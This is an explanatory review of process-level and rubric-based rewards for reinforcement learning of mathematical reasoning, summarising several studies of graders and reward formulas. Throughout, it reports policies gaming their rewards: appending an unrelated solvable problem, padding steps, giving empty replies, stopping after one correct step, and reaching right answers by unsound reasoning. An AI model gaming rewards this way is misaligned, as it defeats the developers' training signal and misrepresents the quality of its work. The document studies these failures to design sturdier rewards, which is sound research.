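When the reward was the verdict alone, the policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. A version of the reward model that gave only an overall verdict, without judging steps, also collapsed after about 400 updates. Judging the solution as a whole therefore doesn't prevent this exploit. Rahman and colleagues prevented it with a format check that gave zero reward unless the solution had exactly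 one answer and nothing after it.

Another formula mixed the verdict $y$ (0 or 1) with the share of steps marked correct, $k$ out of $n$:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The policy responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. It used 19 steps on one problem at update 80 and 39 on the same problem at update 270. If one step is wrong in each case, the extra steps add only about 0.01 to the reward. But when all the attempts in a GRPO group get the same verdict, a difference that small can decide which ones training reinforces.

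A third formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a single-step solution could earn 1, so the policy wrote the whole solution as one step.

Once the format check was in place, the simplest formula, training on the verdict, gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for an outcome reward. The model explained its judgement of each step before giving the verdict. A version that judged the steps without explanations reached 44.1%.

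### Why some reward models last longer

The labels seem to affect which exploits a policy finds. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two 14-billion-parameter reward models on the solutions in PRM800K, one with the human labels and one without any labels. The second model learned from the probabilities that a language model assigned to "+" and "−" marks placed after each step, which indicate where the first error is most likely to be.

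They used both models as rewards, with Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule. When the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on human labels failed after about 30 updates, and the policy began giving empty or nearly empty replies. The unsupervised model lasted until about update 100, when the policy learned to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases and stopped, which earned a reward of 0.99. Two other policies, both specialised in mathematics, completed all 532 updates against the unsupervised model without any sign of hacking.

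To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model the same way as the human-labelled one, but on labels from the unsupervised model. The empty replies disappeared. The policy instead wrote each complete solution as one long step, which avoids separate scoring but at least answers the question. This suggests that the difference came mainly from the labels rather than the training method, though it doesn't explain what is wrong with the human labels.

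The unsupervised model was harder to exploit than its counterpart trained on human labels, though it may be less accurate at locating errors than the best supervised models. Researchers often judge reward models by how well they detect errors, as Yuan and colleagues did when they compared a step-level model with the Rubric Reward Model. Such tests don't measure how long a policy can train on a model's scores before it learns to exploit them.

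### Tying step scores to the answer

One possible fix is to add some outcome rewards. Cheng and colleagues did this for 10% of the training problems and got their most accurate policy, with an average score of 53.3 and no collapse. Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same mixture with their own reward models, but it didn't reliably delay hacking. In one case, hacking began earlier than it did without outcome rewards.

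The balance between the two rewards also matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step-level rewards in a run with a different policy, that policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions. These passed the answer check because they still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

A more thorough repair builds the outcome into the step scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call their version Conditional Reward Modeling. Their model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning goes irrecoverably wrong at step $t$, given that it hasn't done so already. For a solution with $T$ steps, the probability of reaching the correct answer is then

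$$S(T) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(T))$$

and the reward for each step is $r_t = \log(1-h(t))$. The step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, so the total depends only on the estimated chance of success. If the three steps of a solution have a 10%, 20% and 80% chance of going wrong, for example, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 14%. The third step gets most of the blame, with a reward of −1.61, compared with −0.11 and −0.22 for the others.

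This removes the incentive to pad, because no step can earn more than zero, so an extra step cannot raise the total. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training with two other step-level models led the policy to write long, repetitive text, and its accuracy collapsed. Their own model avoided this without any outcome rewards during the policy's training, although the data used to train the model included labels for whether each final answer was correct.

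The resulting policy scored 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary step-level model and 76.2% for outcome rewards alone. On AIME 2024, it scored 43.3%, compared with 10.0% and 30.0%. The large AIME gap comes from a test of only 30 problems, and adding outcome rewards to the new method lowered its score there to 33.3%.

The formula offers less protection against stopping early. A solution that ends after one correct step hasn't gone irrecoverably wrong, so its total reward can be close to zero, the highest possible. The policy in these experiments evidently didn't learn to stop early, since its accuracy improved. Because the formula doesn't require an answer, the reason must be what the reward model had learned or the policy's existing tendency to finish its solutions.

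## Building a grader that scores the whole solution

A step-level model that only checks for errors can give a high score to a solution that stops early or contains no mathematics. A rubric awards points for what a solution must contain, so an empty reply should earn nothing. But someone has to write a rubric for every training problem, and the grader has to apply those rubrics to far more solutions than people could check.

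Mang and colleagues automated both jobs for their Rubric Reward Model (RRM). They used examples from Gemini-2.5-Pro to train a much smaller model to grade.

### Writing the rubrics

Mang and colleagues sampled 10,000 problems from Polaris, a public set of mathematics training problems. They dropped about 1,000 that Gemini answered incorrectly, because they doubted it could write a sensible rubric for a problem it couldn't solve. But the filter checked only final answers, and Gemini sometimes reaches right answers by unsound reasoning, so the filter may have kept some problems that Gemini can't reason through properly.

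Gemini then wrote a 10-point rubric for each remaining problem. Each rubric was meant to target the six known kinds of flaw, follow the general structure of a proof, and favour no particular method.

The prompt illustrates this with a proof that four given points form a square. Stating a strategy earns 1 point, calculating and verifying the necessary properties earns 6, and drawing the conclusion earns 3. A student may use either sides and angles or the diagonals. Proving only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because that is true of any rhombus. The prompt also bans vague criteria such as "rigor" and "clear thinking", and requires actions that a grader can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly.

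The prompt's written instructions target the six kinds of flaw indirectly, without naming them. Requiring a full set of sufficient conditions should penalise a solution that generalises from a few cases, and awarding points for an argument without gaps should penalise Miracle Steps. But the instructions don't mention checking that an operation is allowed, and failing to check this was the most common flaw in Mang and colleagues' count.

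The prompt includes the problem but no answer key or worked solution. If Gemini misunderstands a problem, its rubric may contain the same mistake.

### Training the grader

Gemini next scored sample solutions against the rubrics. Some came from a baseline model and others from Gemini itself, which raised the share of good solutions. Gemini gave a reason and a score for each criterion, then added up the points. When Mang and colleagues checked 1,320 of the scores by hand, they judged 1,301 accurate, 12 too high and 7 too low. This is good evidence that Gemini applied the rubrics correctly, but it doesn't show that the rubrics were good.

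The grader started out as Qwen3-4B-Base, the same model that Mang and colleagues later trained as a policy. Through supervised training on Gemini's examples, it learned to read a problem, a rubric and a solution, and to write an analysis followed by a score. They then trained it for 400 steps with PPO, using the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

where $s_{\text{pred}}$ is the grader's score and $s_{\text{target}}$ is Gemini's. If Gemini gave a solution 3 points and the grader gives it 7, the reward is 0.6.

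This reward works best when the target scores vary. If nearly all the solutions scored 3, a grader could earn almost the full reward by always answering 3. Mang and colleagues therefore sampled the examples to spread the scores more evenly. With a perfectly even spread from 0 to 10, the best constant answer is 5, which earns an average reward of about 0.73.

The formula ignores the written analysis, so during PPO the grader gets full reward for matching Gemini's score, whatever reasons it gives. This is an outcome reward, so the grader could learn to reach the right score for bad reasons, the same weakness that Mang and colleagues want it to correct in the policy. PPO made the grader's scores more accurate than supervised training alone did, and more consistent across repeated gradings of the same solution, but neither measure tests whether its analysis is sound.

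### Scoring the point-reflection solution

Returning to the point-reflection problem, we can divide the earlier invented rubric into smaller criteria to see how a grader might apply it. **This is an illustration: neither the rubric nor the scores come from Gemini or the RRM.**

| | Criterion | Points available | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives a workable plan, such as reversing P six times or looking for a pattern | 1 | 1 |
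| B | Finds the three moves that undo P, in the right order, or an equivalent formula | 2 | 2 |
| C | Treats all three moves together as one application of P | 2 | 0 |
| D | Accounts for all six applications, by reversing each one or by proving that P repeats | 3 | 0 |
| E | Reaches a final answer that follows from the work | 2 | 0 |

The flawed solution begins at S₆ = (−7, −1) and treats each move as a full reversal of P.

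| Line of the solution | What the point really is | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to reverse P six times | – | Meets A: 1 point |
| Reflects in the y-axis and writes S₅ = (7, −1) | A third of the way from S₆ to S₅ | Right move, wrong label |
| Moves down 2 and writes S₄ = (7, −3) | Two thirds of the way from S₆ to S₅ | Right move, wrong label |
| Reflects in the x-axis and writes S₃ = (7, 3) | S₅ | Meets B: 2 points. Fails C, having counted one reversal as three |
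| Reflects in the y-axis and writes S₂ = (−7, 3) | A third of the way from S₅ to S₄ | No further points |
| Moves down 2 and writes S₁ = (−7, 1) | Two thirds of the way from S₅ to S₄ | No further points |
| Reflects in the x-axis and writes S₀ = (−7, −1) | S₄ | Fails D, having reversed P only twice |
| Gives (−7, −1) as the answer | Equal to S₀, because P repeats | Fails E, since the work doesn't establish this |

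The total is 3 out of 10. The miscount is fairly easy to spot in the original solution, because its six moves appear under just two headings, one for reversing the sixth application of P and one for reversing the fifth, and the other four applications are missing.

Small changes in wording could change the score considerably. If criterion D were "works back from S₆ to S₀", a grader might well award its 3 points, because the labels do run from S₅ down to S₀. If the grader also gave 2 points for E because the answer is correct, the solution would score 8.

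*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes using a jury of three leading language models to grade solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers first had to substantially revise most of the rubrics by hand. Even then, small problems with their wording often misled the jury and were a major source of disagreement with human graders.

### How well the grader finds unsound solutions

Mang and colleagues compared the RRM with two alternatives at detecting false positives. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that really are false positives) and recall (the share of false positives that the method flags):

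$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Method | Preparation for the task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Trained on Gemini's rubric scores, and given a rubric for each problem | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-4B used as a verifier | Prompted with descriptions of the six kinds of flaw | 0.549 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a step-level model | Trained by other researchers on different data | 0.381 |

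Mang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best result for the RRM and for the step-level model. In both cases, this meant flagging anything below full marks, so a solution that scored 9 out of 10 on the rubric counted as a suspected false positive.

It is hard to tell how much of the RRM's lead comes from the rubric, because neither of the other models had comparable training. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes training the step-level model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, using its own step and trajectory rewards rather than rubric scores. Qwen3-4B was given a prompt but no further training.

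Mang and colleagues don't say who decided which solutions in this test were false positives. It was probably Gemini, because they used it to judge false positives for the rest of their analysis after comparing it with human annotators. If so, the test favours the RRM, which learned to reproduce Gemini's scores.

An F1 score also depends on how common false positives are. Among the human-checked correct answers from the outcome-trained model, 38% were false positives. If the test solutions had the same rate, a method that flagged every solution would score about 0.55, no worse than the prompted verifier.

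The RRM's scores carry useful information across their range. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% were false positives, compared with 17.6% of those it scored 10. A policy trained on these scores would therefore usually get more reward for sound reasoning. But if the labels are right, **about one in six perfect scores would reward unsound reasoning**.

The true rate may be lower. In the comparison with human annotators, Gemini caught 295 of the 304 false positives they had identified, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 solutions they considered sound, or 17%. If Gemini labelled the detection test and made false alarms at the same rate, it would have flagged about 17% of the top-scoring solutions even if all of them were sound. Sound solutions with full marks are probably clearer than average, so Gemini may make fewer false alarms on them. The true rate still isn't zero, because Mang and colleagues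 mention false positives to which Gemini itself gave full rubric marks, and they acknowledge that a rubric reward can't correct these.

### Is it the rubric or the teacher?

Gemini drafted the list of flaws, filtered the problems, wrote the rubrics, supplied some of the solutions and scored them all. So the RRM may do well mainly because it imitates a much stronger model, in which case the rubrics might add little.

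Mang and colleagues argue that the rubrics themselves matter. They think step-level models are often too generic to catch subtle flaws, whereas a rubric focuses the grader on what a particular problem requires. They also point out that the RRM outperformed a verifier of the same size with information about all six kinds of flaw. A score from 0 to 10 also allows partial credit for work that is nearly right, unlike a yes-or-no verdict.

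These are good reasons to expect rubrics to help, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The missing control is a second Qwen3-4B grader, trained to predict Gemini's scores for the same solutions without seeing a rubric. If it detected false positives as well as the RRM does, the improvement would come from Gemini's scores, and the grader wouldn't need a rubric when it marks a solution. A stricter control would also have Gemini score the solutions without rubrics.

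*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a rubric on graders with no special training. Experts gave scores from 0 to 7 to 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems. Six language models then graded proofs from this collection with and without a marking scheme, a rubric that lists where a proof earns and loses points. The table gives the share of the models' scores within one point of the experts' scores, and Kendall's τ, which measures how well a grader's ranking of the proofs agrees with the experts' (1 is perfect agreement).

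| Grader | Within 1 point, no scheme | Within 1 point, with scheme | τ, no scheme | τ, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5% | 72.8% | 0.435 | 0.477 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 74.9% | 0.404 | 0.536 |
| o4-mini | 49.5% | 69.5% | 0.430 | 0.505 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36.6% | 70.0% | 0.319 | 0.488 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 68.5% | 0.102 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 50.4% | 0.208 | 0.377 |

Every grader agreed better with the experts when it had a marking scheme. Without one, the graders scored solutions too high, by an average of 1.5 points for Gemini and 2.6 for DeepSeek-R1. The scheme reduced these errors to 0.2 and 0.4 points. Inflated scores are worrying in a reward because they reinforce incomplete proofs. A reference solution was not an adequate substitute for a scheme. With only a reference solution, Gemini came within one point of the experts 39.9% of the time, barely more than with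 neither.

Part of this improvement arose because the experts had used the same schemes as a guide, so a grader given the scheme could divide up the points as they had. This can bring its scores closer to theirs without making it any better at finding errors. Rankings are more informative here, since a grader that is too generous by a constant amount still ranks the proofs correctly. DeepSeek-R1's rankings improved greatly, but o3's improved only slightly. For training with GRPO, better rankings should matter more than a uniform reduction in generosity.

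Gemini also wrote these marking schemes, basing them on reference solutions. The experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. Nobody has shown that the RRM's rubrics, which Gemini wrote from the problem alone, are as good.

Human graders can disagree even when they have a detailed marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to olympiad problems, designed to lose particular points in the marking scheme. Two expert annotators scored the 48 resulting solutions out of 7. They gave identical scores on only 58% of them, though they were within one point on 85%. None of the 20 language models tested matched the overall agreement between the experts.

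### Criteria from steps that recur

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from actual attempts at a problem. It assumes that a step found in many correct solutions is probably necessary, while a step found in only one may be a mistake or a detour.

The problems included images, and many were in geometry. The policy was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that can read images. After one pass of training on final answers, it made eight attempts at each problem. If more than three attempts reached the right answer, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, compared them and turned their common steps into criteria. Its prompt included a warning that a calculation could recur and still be wrong, and an instruction to return no rubric if the attempts were too muddled.

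This produced rubrics for 26,144 of 38,870 problems (67%), with an average of about 3.5 criteria each. Two graduate students rated 100 of the rubrics for relevance and correctness, and the average rating was 4.18 out of 5. During training, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, checked whether the solution met each criterion, and the rubric score was the share of criteria met. Chen and colleagues call such yes-or-no criteria "atomic". Neither gpt-oss model needed the images as input.

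The method doesn't require people or a proprietary model to write the criteria, but it depends on what the policy can already do. It can't produce a rubric for a problem the policy rarely solves, and unsound answers are most common on hard problems. A flaw that most of the correct attempts share won't become a criterion. For example, if they all divide by x without ruling out zero, the rubric is unlikely to include a check for zero. A sound solution that takes an unusual approach may also lose points because it lacks the common steps.

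Jia and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the control missing from the RRM study. They trained policies with answer rewards alone, with a judge that had no problem-specific rubric, and with both the judge and the rubrics. They measured how often a correct final answer agreed with the conclusion of the policy's working, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and consistent with the working | Correct but inconsistent |
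|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 53.8% | 47.1% | 6.7% |
| With a judge but no rubrics | 53.1% | 49.4% | 3.7% |
| With a judge and rubrics | 55.3% | 53.2% | 2.0% |

Adding a judge raised the share of correct, consistent answers by 2.4 percentage points, and giving it rubrics added another 3.8. Since the judge was the same in both cases, this is better evidence for rubrics than the RRM's detection test. It still doesn't fully separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the teacher model that wrote them, which was larger than the judge and had seen the correct answers. The measure also catches only some bad reasoning. It would fail a solution that derives 11 and then answers 12, but pass one that reaches 12 by a Miracle Step and gives that answer.

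### Criteria from good and bad attempts

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, also used incorrect attempts, so that their rubrics could include mistakes that models actually make. They had GPT-5 attempt each problem several times and used the answer key to separate the correct attempts from the incorrect ones. GPT-5 then compared the two groups and wrote a rubric of at most eight items. Some items describe steps a solution should include, while others describe errors to avoid or especially elegant approaches. One further item checks the final answer.

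In one of their problems, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Under the rubric, the solution should multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract 2 to get 10. The rubric also lists a specific error, forgetting the 2 when expanding, which is much more precise than a general instruction to check the algebra.

But these criteria favour one method. A student could instead eliminate x and solve 3y² − 12y + 4 = 0. This gives xy = 3y − 1 = 5 ± 2√6, and since the two values are reciprocals, xy + 1/(xy) = 10. The solution is sound but includes none of the three expected steps. Mang and colleagues' instruction to favour no method was meant to prevent such criteria.

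Xie and colleagues used Gemini-3-Flash to check 51,583 rubric items, and it rated 98.0% of them valid. On a sample of 100 items, two of the researchers agreed with 92% of its verdicts. The check covered whether each item was correct, relevant and of the right type, but not whether the rubric as a whole was complete or fair to other methods. In a separate test, the grader, gpt-oss-20b, matched human annotators' decisions on whether a solution satisfied an item in 89.3% of 664 cases.

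In the same test, solutions with correct answers included 74% of the recommended steps, and those with wrong answers included 25%. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores reflect reasoning quality. It shows that the scores are related to whether the answer is right, but an outcome reward already measures that. A harder test is whether the scores separate sound solutions from unsound ones that reach the same answer.

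Sorting attempts by the answer key makes that distinction harder to learn. A false positive is grouped with the correct attempts, so the model that writes the rubric is given it as an example of good work. AutoRubric has the same problem, although in both methods the model may detect the flaw when it compares the attempts.

*OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026), two methods for more general tasks, add a further check. They derive each rubric from answers that people preferred and rejected, have a model judge the same answers using the rubric, and keep the rubric only if the model's verdict matches the human preference. To apply this check to false positives, researchers would need sound and unsound solutions with the same correct answer, and a reliable way to tell them apart before they had a rubric.

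## Turning rubric scores into a training signal

To train a policy on a grader's verdicts, the developer has to convert them into a number for each attempt and decide how to combine that number with the result of the final-answer check. Both choices affect which attempts training reinforces, even if the rubric and grader stay the same.

### From verdicts to a number

The simplest method is holistic: the grader writes a single score for the whole solution, as the Rubric Reward Model does.

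Alternatively, the grader answers yes or no for each criterion, and a program adds up the results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the solution meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe errors have negative weights. The clip turns any total below 0 into 0.

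The invented rubric for the point-reflection problem had criteria worth 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 points. Suppose we add a −2 penalty for treating a single move as a full reversal. The flawed solution meets the first two criteria and makes that error, so it scores (1 + 2 − 2)/10 = 0.1, while an empty reply scores 0.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) instead phrases each error as something to avoid and gives it a positive weight. The flawed solution then scores 3/12 = 0.25, and the empty reply scores 2/12 = 0.17 for avoiding the error. Under GRPO, the advantages stay the same because the change shifts and rescales every attempt's score in the same way. The two versions differ only when the clip applies, because the clip gives a solution whose penalties exceed its points the same score as one that earned nothing.

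Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for errors to avoid. They also tried showing the grader the same criteria and labels and having it assign a single holistic score from 1 to 10. The holistic score gave the strongest results overall in medicine and science. They consider fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle.

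One reason for this brittleness is that each criterion's weight is fixed, however hard the criterion is to meet. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward (ignoring the clip) is the weighted sum of these probabilities. A policy can therefore make up for missing the crucial step by meeting several easy criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how much it matters how rubric criteria are combined into a reward. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to give medical advice, then had a language model score the advice on separate criteria written by physicians. The untrained model scored 54.1. Training on a weighted sum reduced this to 26.0. Training on the same criteria in groups, where a group earned reward only if the answer met all its criteria, gave 34.9, and training on a holistic score gave 36.7. Each alternative therefore recovered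 less than 40% of the lost points. In science, regrouping or holistic scoring without any rewriting recovered at most 3.2 points.

A weighted sum also ignores how criteria depend on each other. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes this as treating the rubric like an unordered checklist. In the point-reflection rubric, the final answer can follow from the work only if the work accounts for all six applications. A grader that marks these two criteria separately might fail the work for not accounting for all six and still give credit for an answer that follows from the work.

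According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), criteria with the same weight can contribute different amounts to the reward, because a grader's scores can separate met from unmet criteria more sharply for some criteria than for others.

### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a problem. The first is sound and gives the right answer. The second reaches the right answer by a Miracle Step. The third is sound apart from an arithmetic slip near the end, which makes the answer wrong. The fourth is nonsense. The rubric scores in this example are invented.

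| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage | ¾ rubric + ¼ outcome | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.34 | 1.000 | +1.41 |
| Miracle Step, right answer | 1 | +1.00 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.550 | +0.04 |
| Sound with a slip, wrong answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.525 | −0.04 |
| Nonsense, wrong answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −1.34 | 0.075 | −1.41 |

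The outcome reward pays for the answer alone, so it discourages the nearly perfect argument as strongly as the nonsense.

The rubric rewards the argument, so the two middle attempts swap ranks. But GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token, so the +0.45 also reinforces the arithmetic slip.

With the mixture, the middle attempts almost cancel out. The policy still learns to prefer the sound solution to the nonsense, but learns very little about Miracle Steps.

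A small change in the mixture would tip the balance. The Miracle Step gains the outcome part of the reward but trails the slip by 0.3 on the rubric. If the rubric has weight $a$ and the outcome has weight $1-a$, the Miracle Step comes out ahead whenever

$$1 - a > 0.3a$$

This is true for any rubric weight below about 77%. With an even split, the Miracle Step's advantage is +0.49. If a more lenient grader gave the Miracle Step 0.6 instead of 0.4, the rubric would need a weight of about 91% to put the slip ahead.

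So why include the outcome at all? It limits the damage when the policy fools the grader. Suppose the nonsense is persuasive enough to earn a rubric score of 1.0. With the rubric alone, training would reinforce it as strongly as the sound solution. With the three-quarters mixture, its reward of 0.75 would still be slightly above the group's average of 0.71. With an even split, it would fall below average, and training would discourage it. **More weight on the outcome protects against a fooled grader, but it also pays more for lucky answers.**

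### Multiplying, gating and vetoing

A developer can use one signal to determine when the other counts, instead of choosing a fixed mixture of the two. The table shows the results of four such rules, and of an even mixture for comparison, on the same attempts. The results for the gate assume that the final answer is the rubric's only factual criterion. The results for the veto assume that the rubric lists the Miracle Step's flaw as an error and that the grader detects it.

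| Rule | Sound, right | Miracle Step | Slip | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | +1.33 | +0.49 | −0.49 | −1.33 |
| Outcome × rubric | +1.59 | +0.12 | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| Process criteria count only if a factual one fails | +0.82 | +0.82 | 0.00 | −1.63 |
| Process scores count only if every answer is wrong | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Even mixture with a veto | +1.63 | −0.88 | 0.00 | −0.75 |

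**Multiplication** rewards only attempts that do well on both measures. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares it with addition in a related setting, where the second signal comes from a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the policy's outputs from human ones. On a coding task with an easy exploit, hacked solutions still earned some reward under addition, but under multiplication their reward fell to zero once the discriminator detected them. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference. The drawback of multiplying by a rubric score is that every wrong answer still gets zero, so a careful attempt with a small mistake earns no more than nonsense.

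*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RGR-GRPO, a method that uses factual criteria as a **gate** for the full reward. OpenAI's o3 writes a solution to each problem, then a rubric with factual criteria for intermediate results and the final answer, and process criteria for essential steps and valid logic. An attempt that meets every factual criterion gets the full reward of 1. Any other attempt gets a reward equal to the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

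This lets the policy use a sound method that the rubric's author didn't foresee. But the gate skips the process criteria whenever all the facts are right, as they are in many false positives. It catches a Miracle Step only if a factual criterion covers an intermediate result that the attempt lacks.

The process criteria also contributed little to accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, training on final answers gave an average benchmark score of 52.3. Factual criteria alone gave 53.5, and adding process criteria gave 53.7. In the full method, where the policy also rewrites its best attempt using a list of the criteria it failed, adding process criteria raised the average from 55.2 to 55.8. Bi and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from these figures whether the process criteria improved the reasoning behind right answers.

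*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses an even narrower gate, with a step-level reward model instead of a rubric. It trains on final answers and uses the step scores only if every attempt in the group is wrong. This is common on hard problems. Before training, a seven-billion-parameter policy got no attempt right on 41.7% of problems from one mathematics dataset, and an outcome reward gives no training signal on those problems. The step scores supply one without overriding a correct answer. But because they aren't used when any attempt is right, the method does nothing about Miracle Steps. In the four-attempt group, two answers are right, so the advantages are the same as under an outcome reward.

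A **veto** does the opposite, taking reward away from a right answer. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, with half the reward for the answer and half for the rubric. Each rubric can include pitfalls, which are specific mistakes to avoid. If the grader confirms that an attempt made one of these mistakes, the attempt loses its credit for both the answer and the rubric.

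In the example, the veto pushes the Miracle Step below the nonsense. But it works only for flaws that the rubric lists, and it makes the grader's errors more serious, because a false alarm would reduce a sound solution's reward to zero. The slip would also get zero if the rubric listed it.

The rubrics raised the model's average score on a group of general and academic benchmarks to 67.74, from 66.25 with only an answer reward. Scoring each criterion separately, and crediting only the text up to the sentence that settled it, raised the average to 68.04. Tian and colleagues did not test the veto on its own, and the answer-only run used a different batch size. The grader was not given the images, so it relied on any descriptions of them in the criteria.

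### Giving each step its own rubric credit

In the four-attempt example, each of these rules gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so none of them can discourage the arithmetic slip without also discouraging the sound steps around it. Xie and colleagues measured how often a single score for the whole solution would reward wrong steps or penalise right ones. They collected 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge every step. It judged 18.2% of the steps to be wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% to be right in solutions with wrong answers.

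The first figure understates how many solutions were affected. Half of the 388 solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step.

The second figure is harder to interpret. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so it counted a step as right if it followed properly from a mistake. Discouraging such a step does little harm, because the step doesn't help solve the problem. Xie and colleagues also sorted the solutions by final answer, not by rubric score, so the figures directly describe an outcome reward, and a single rubric score might do better.

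Their remedy, Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), has three parts.

The policy writes its solution under numbered step headings. For each criterion, the grader decides whether the solution meets it and which step it concerns. Recommended steps share a total of +0.8, errors share −1.0, and bonuses for elegant or unusual reasoning share +1.0. If a rubric recommends four steps, each is worth +0.2. If it has only one bonus, that bonus is worth more than all the recommended steps together. When the grader and human annotators both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

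**Normalisation.** The credit in step $k$ of attempt $i$ adds up to $d_{k,i}$. SRaR compares this with the credit for step $k$ in the other attempts:

$$\bar d_{k,i} = \frac{d_{k,i} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover only the attempts in which the grader linked a criterion to step $k$. If those attempts all earn the same credit for step $k$, the step gets zero.

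Matching steps by number is crude, since the second step of one attempt may correspond to the third step of another. *FaithMed* (2026), a method for medical reasoning, instead compares steps that have similar contexts and retrieved evidence.

**A two-part advantage.** Every token in step $k$ gets the sum of an outcome advantage and the step's rubric term:

$$\hat A_{i,k} = A_i + \bar d_{k,i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, computed from a reward that is 90% for the right answer and 10% for following the format.

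Suppose three of four attempts are right, and the fourth makes a listed error in step 3 that leads to a wrong answer. The other attempts earn equal credit for step 3, and all four follow the format. The fourth attempt's outcome advantage is −1.73, and its rubric term for step 3 is also −1.73, so the faulty step gets a total of −3.46. Its other steps still get −1.73 if they are as good as the corresponding steps in the other attempts. SRaR thus penalises the error most, but it reduces the penalty on a good step in a failed attempt only if that step is better than the corresponding steps in other attempts.

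The correction may not apply to a Miracle Step. If a derivation is missing altogether, the grader may have no step to link to the unmet criterion, and its instructions allow it to report that no step is relevant. Every line of the attempt then keeps its positive outcome advantage.

### What step-wise credit achieved

Xie and colleagues compared SRaR with giving each solution a single rubric score, using the same rubrics, grader and training problems. They also trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that rewarded final answers. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks. The soundness and looping figures are for the 8B model on AIME 2025.

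| Measure | Untrained | Final answers | Single rubric score | SRaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8B model | 53.4% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy, 32B model | 54.6% | 72.3% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Right answer, every step sound | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | – | 10 of 29 (34.5%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Looping attempts | 56.8% | – | 48.1% | 26.5% |
| Self-correction phrases per attempt | 0.9 | – | 25.4 | 14.8 |

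SRaR's strongest result is in accuracy, where it beat the single rubric score by 3.57 points with the smaller model and 2.75 with the larger one. On the smaller model, it also beat the single score by 2.9 to 4.3 points when the rubrics contained only recommended steps, only errors or only bonuses. This suggests that the benefit comes from how SRaR assigns credit and doesn't depend on one type of criterion. Replacing the grader with a four-billion-parameter model reduced SRaR's accuracy to 71.0%, still above the single-score baseline. On four coding benchmarks, the gains over a single score were much smaller, from 0.2 to 1.5 points.

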